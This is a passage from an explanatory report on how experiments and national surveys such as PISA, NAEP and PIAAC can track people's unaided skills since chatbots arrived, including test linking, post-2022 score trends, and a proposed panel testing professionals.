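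The guidelines also include monitoring AI use and keeping the model version fixed, which should help. A stricter rule would require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, to claim a new effect. This would prevent some false findings, but studies would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had 110 participants and would need about 187. Recruiting that many would be hard because volunteers are already scarce. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

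The most promising design is probably a supervised day or two in which everyone does several assigned tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. This prevents people from withholding tasks, makes secret AI use difficult, and compares each person with themselves. Some people will refuse to work without AI even for a day, so researchers should report how many declined and ask them how much they use AI and what they think they gain from it. Readers can then judge how unusual the volunteers were.

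## How can a country keep a long-run record of unaided ability?

To find out whether its population is getting better or worse at working without AI, a country has to test a random sample of people under supervision and repeat a comparable test every few years. An experiment shows only what a few dozen volunteers could do at one time. Three large surveys already run repeated tests of this kind for school subjects and basic adult skills.

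### How the surveys work

PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The OECD also runs PIAAC, a survey of literacy, numeracy and problem solving among people aged 16 to 65, who take the test at home with an interviewer present.

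The third survey is the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Its main tests follow what schools currently teach. It also has separate long-term trend tests, which are taken on paper and have kept largely the same questions since the 1970s.

The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* describes how Scotland took part in PISA. The organisers drew schools at random, giving larger schools a greater chance, then drew pupils at random within each school. This gave every pupil about the same overall chance of selection. A school with 200 eligible pupils is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 100, but if each school tests 40 pupils, a pupil in the larger school is half as likely to be picked once that school is chosen. Trained administrators ran the two-hour sittings from a script, and independent monitors watched some of them. In all, 3,066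 pupils from 115 schools and colleges took part.

PISA produces estimates for whole groups and gives pupils no individual marks. Pupils therefore don't have the motive to cheat that undermines most unsupervised tests, but they also lack the usual reason to try hard.

### Linking one year to the next

Suppose pupils get 60% of the questions right in one round and 55% in the next. Either the pupils have become weaker or the questions have become harder. To tell which, organisers keep some questions secret and use them again. A simple model of a typical pupil's chance P of answering a question correctly is

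ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b,

where θ is the pupil's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If P on an old question falls from 60% to 55%, the left side falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The question has not changed, so ability must have fallen by about 0.2. If the same pupils have only a 45% chance on a new question, that question is about 0.4 harder than the old one. It can then serve as a link to the next round, and the organisers can eventually retire the old one.

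A question can become easier for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as a change in the syllabus. PISA's organisers therefore use many questions and allow for the remaining uncertainty, which they call linking error. If the sampling error is 2 points in each round and the linking error is 3, the standard error of the change is √(2² + 2² + 3²), or 4.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±8. Testing every pupil in both rounds would only narrow it to about ±6.

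NAEP's long-term tests avoid most of this problem by hardly changing, but they can't cover much of what schools have started teaching since the 1970s.

### What has happened since ChatGPT?

PISA's 2022 round took place almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November that year. American 13-year-olds took NAEP's long-term tests in the last months of both 2022 and 2024. The table combines figures from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* and *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) with figures from *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026) by NAGB, the board that sets policy for NAEP. PISA and NAEP points are on different scales.

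| Test | Change up to 2022 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| PISA reading, age 15 | About −14 (from 2015) | −14 (to 2025) |
| PISA mathematics, age 15 | −15 (from 2018) | −9 (to 2025) |
| PISA science, age 15 | Slow decline after 2009 | No significant change (to 2025) |
| NAEP long-term mathematics, age 13 | Almost −10 (from 2020) | No significant change (to late 2024) |
| NAEP long-term reading, age 13 | About −4 (from 2020) | No significant change (to late 2024) |
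| NAEP long-term mathematics and reading, age 9 | Down (from 2020) | +4 in each (to early 2025) |

PISA's 2025 averages were the lowest so far in all three subjects. Students around age 15 typically gain about 20 points a year, although the OECD warns against converting every difference into years of schooling. Half of the ten-year fall in reading, and an even larger share of the fall in mathematics, came before 2022, so chatbots can't have caused that part of the decline. After 2022, reading scores fell faster, by almost 5 points a year instead of 2, while the fall in mathematics slowed slightly.

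Some results can't be divided this way. NCES, the government statistics agency that runs NAEP, reports in *The Nation's Report Card Reveals Declining Scores for Students* (2025) that American twelfth-graders had their lowest average reading score since 1992 and their lowest mathematics score since 2005. But NCES gave these tests in early 2024 and the previous ones in 2019, so the fall covers the whole pandemic as well as ChatGPT's first year. The weakest students' scores were already falling before the pandemic.

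The latest results for adults are too early to show much effect of AI, so they are most useful as a baseline of what adults could do just before it became common. PIAAC's second cycle tested 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Literacy had improved since the first cycle only in Finland and Denmark, and numeracy in eight places (International Education News, *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?*, 2024). The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023 (LoveReading, *OECD report confirms that adult literacy in England has declined*).

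### Why the surveys can't identify the cause

Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from a federation of teachers' unions, lists excessive AI use among the causes of the poor PISA results. In its own discussion of why reading has declined, the OECD points to weaker concentration, classroom disruption, absence from school, changing reading habits and the after-effects of the pandemic, but doesn't list AI. It also says its evidence doesn't support one simple explanation.

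A survey has no control group. Chatbots reached most countries at about the same time, and students within each country chose how much to use them. In OECD countries, 46% of students use a chatbot to help them learn at least once a week. Students who use AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as summarising or drafting, score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't, but students who use AI weekly for general purposes do about as well as non-users (OECD). Using AI for schoolwork tasks may have harmed students' learning, or weaker students may have given it more of their work.

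Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores rose by 16 points in Türkiye and did not change in the United Kingdom, where students could use the same chatbots as elsewhere. So AI doesn't make a national decline inevitable, although these countries might have done better without it. The length of school closures doesn't explain the differences between countries on its own either. Reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden, which had no closures in the spring of 2020, and did not change significantly in Costa Rica, where schools closed for about 20 weeks.

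To find the cause, researchers need experiments like the one in the Turkish high school. Surveys can then show whether the effects in those experiments are large enough to explain what is happening nationally.

### Reading a rise or a fall

A change in the average score can come from something other than a change in skill. Each possible explanation needs its own check.

| What may have changed | One way to check |
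|---|---|
| Skill | See whether a separate supervised test of the same subject moved in the same direction |
| Effort | Offer a randomly chosen few a surprise payment for correct answers, and see whether their lead over the others grows from round to round |
| Who took the test | Use existing records to compare those who took part with everyone drawn |
| Test format | Give the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups in the same year |
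| Hidden help | Send monitors to randomly chosen sittings without warning, and see whether scores are lower there |

The first check had mixed results for the United States. In PISA, mathematics scores barely changed after 2022, but reading scores fell by 14 points. In NAEP, 13-year-olds' scores showed no significant change in either subject. The difference in age between the two surveys' students may explain the mismatch in reading.

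Effort is harder to judge. Students in most countries reported less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of hasty readers, who answered very simple reading questions quickly and wrongly, rose by about five percentage points between 2018 and 2025. If haste lowered each hasty reader's score by 100 points, this increase would lower the average by about 5 points, much less than the fall in reading scores over those years.

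The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looks for signs that students tired more in 2025 than in earlier rounds. Because the organisers assign test booklets at random, analysts can compare students who took the reading test in the first hour with those who took it in the second. The second group scored more than 10 points lower, but the gap was no wider in 2025 than before. Students were also slightly less likely to tick the same answer to every question in a set about belonging at school, for example by agreeing both that they were lonely and that they found it easy to make friends.

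The OECD concludes that fatigue did not play a significant role in the trends. However, students who make little effort from the start can't reduce it much by the second hour, so this comparison could miss a general fall in effort. Lower effort probably explains some of the decline in reading, but the evidence suggests it doesn't explain most of it. Surprise payments to students would show much more clearly how much effort matters.

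The sample can also change. In PISA 2025, Scotland's pupil participation rate was 80.1%, just above the required 80%, and Scotland excluded 7.9% of eligible pupils, above the 5% guideline. About a quarter of participating countries and regions exceeded that guideline. Scottish officials used school records to compare the pupils who took part with everyone eligible in the sample. Participants had slightly better earlier results, with an average numeracy level of 4.75, compared with 4.68 for the whole eligible sample. The pattern was similar in 2022, so Scotland's scores may be slightly too high in both years, with little effect on the trend.

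NAEP is moving to new devices, and NAGB's *May 2026 General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026) mention "bridge studies" to support the move. Such studies compare results on the old and new equipment, so that analysts don't mistake the effect of a different screen or keyboard for a change in skill.

Hidden help would raise scores, so it can't explain why they fell, but it could conceal part of a decline. Organisers should check for it if scores suddenly rise.

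### Gaps in the American record

Long records are easy to break. In February 2025 the US Department of Education cancelled the long-term trend test for 17-year-olds, less than a month before it was due to start (Education Week (2025)). That test last took place in 2012. KQED reports that NAGB then scrapped the 2029 long-term tests and all NAEP writing tests to cut costs. NAGB's *Assessment Schedule* (2026), which covers 2028 to 2032, lists neither.

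A department spokeswoman told The Hill that the test for 17-year-olds had been cancelled several times before (*With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags*). That is true, but because of those cancellations, this age group has no score from just before ChatGPT, and no later test is scheduled. Losing a measure of writing is particularly unfortunate, because writing is among the schoolwork that students can most easily give to AI.

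NAEP costs about $190 million a year, according to APM Reports (2025). Its main reading and mathematics tests continue, and the 2026 results are due in early 2027. PISA can't fill all the gaps. More than 40% of the American students who took its 2025 tests did not complete the questionnaire (Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026)). This makes it harder to relate their scores to their backgrounds or habits.

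### A panel for professional skills

None of the three surveys tests legal drafting, medical diagnosis or scientific research. PISA's new test of computational problem solving comes closest to covering programming, but students build and debug programs from ready-made blocks, which is far from professional programming. In OECD countries, 26% of students reached the top two levels. The test was new in 2025, so there are no scores from 15-year-olds before AI to compare with these.

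Licensing exams test professional skills, but mostly those of newcomers. The PERFORMS scheme for people who read mammograms is a better model because it repeatedly tests people already in the job, though only on one kind of task. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* argues for assessing skills directly instead of inferring them from qualifications. The same argument applies to professionals, whose qualifications may be decades old.

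A professional panel would be a group of practitioners who take supervised tests every few years. It would need a bank of secret tasks, some of them repeated from one round to the next. Programming languages and laws change, so the organisers would have to replace tasks gradually and link the new ones to the old, as PISA does. Tasks would go out of date more slowly if lawyers were given a fictional statute, or doctors old cases with known outcomes. Research would be the hardest to test, because nobody can complete a project in an afternoon. Participants could instead look for the flaw in a study or plan an experiment, but this would test only part of the skill.

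Marking must also stay consistent over time. If examiners become stricter, lawyers will appear to have got worse. To check for this, the organisers could keep the old answers and mix some of them with the new ones, without telling the examiners which are which.

Practitioners would need to be paid for their time, and that pay should keep pace with their earnings so that later groups have similar reasons to take part and try hard. Their employers and licensing boards should never see individual results. If a poor score could cost someone a job, the motive to cheat would return, and the people most worried about their scores would stay away.

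The organisers should draw the panel at random from professional registers where these exist, and record how much each person uses AI. They should also include people who have used AI very little, although those who avoid it by choice may be unusual in other ways. If the organisers published their methods, refusal rates, anonymised results and retired tasks, outsiders could check whether the groups were comparable.

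### People who trained before AI

The panel would be most informative if it started soon. For example, organisers could test lawyers who qualified in 2022 now, in 2026, and test those who qualified in 2026 in 2030. Both groups would have four years' experience when tested, but only the first would have trained before AI was common.

If nobody tests the first group until 2030, its members will have eight years' experience and the younger lawyers will have four. If the first group then does better, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was their training or their extra four years of work. Recruiting more people would not help, because almost everyone with four years' experience in 2030 will have trained when AI was available. Old test results could partly replace the missing group, lawyers with four years' experience who trained before AI was available, but only if someone kept the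 tasks and recorded the conditions.

Even in 2026 the comparison is imperfect, because many lawyers who qualified in 2022 have used AI for most of their working lives, and their unaided skills may already have changed. Testing the same people again later would show whether those skills continue to change, and comparing them with newer lawyers would show whether the newcomers ever acquired the same skills. An employer would need to know which was happening, because practice might restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it would need to be taught from the beginning.

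A baseline for literacy and numeracy already exists. Researchers will be able to compare 25-year-olds in the next round of PIAAC with those tested in 2022 and 2023, who had left school before ChatGPT appeared.
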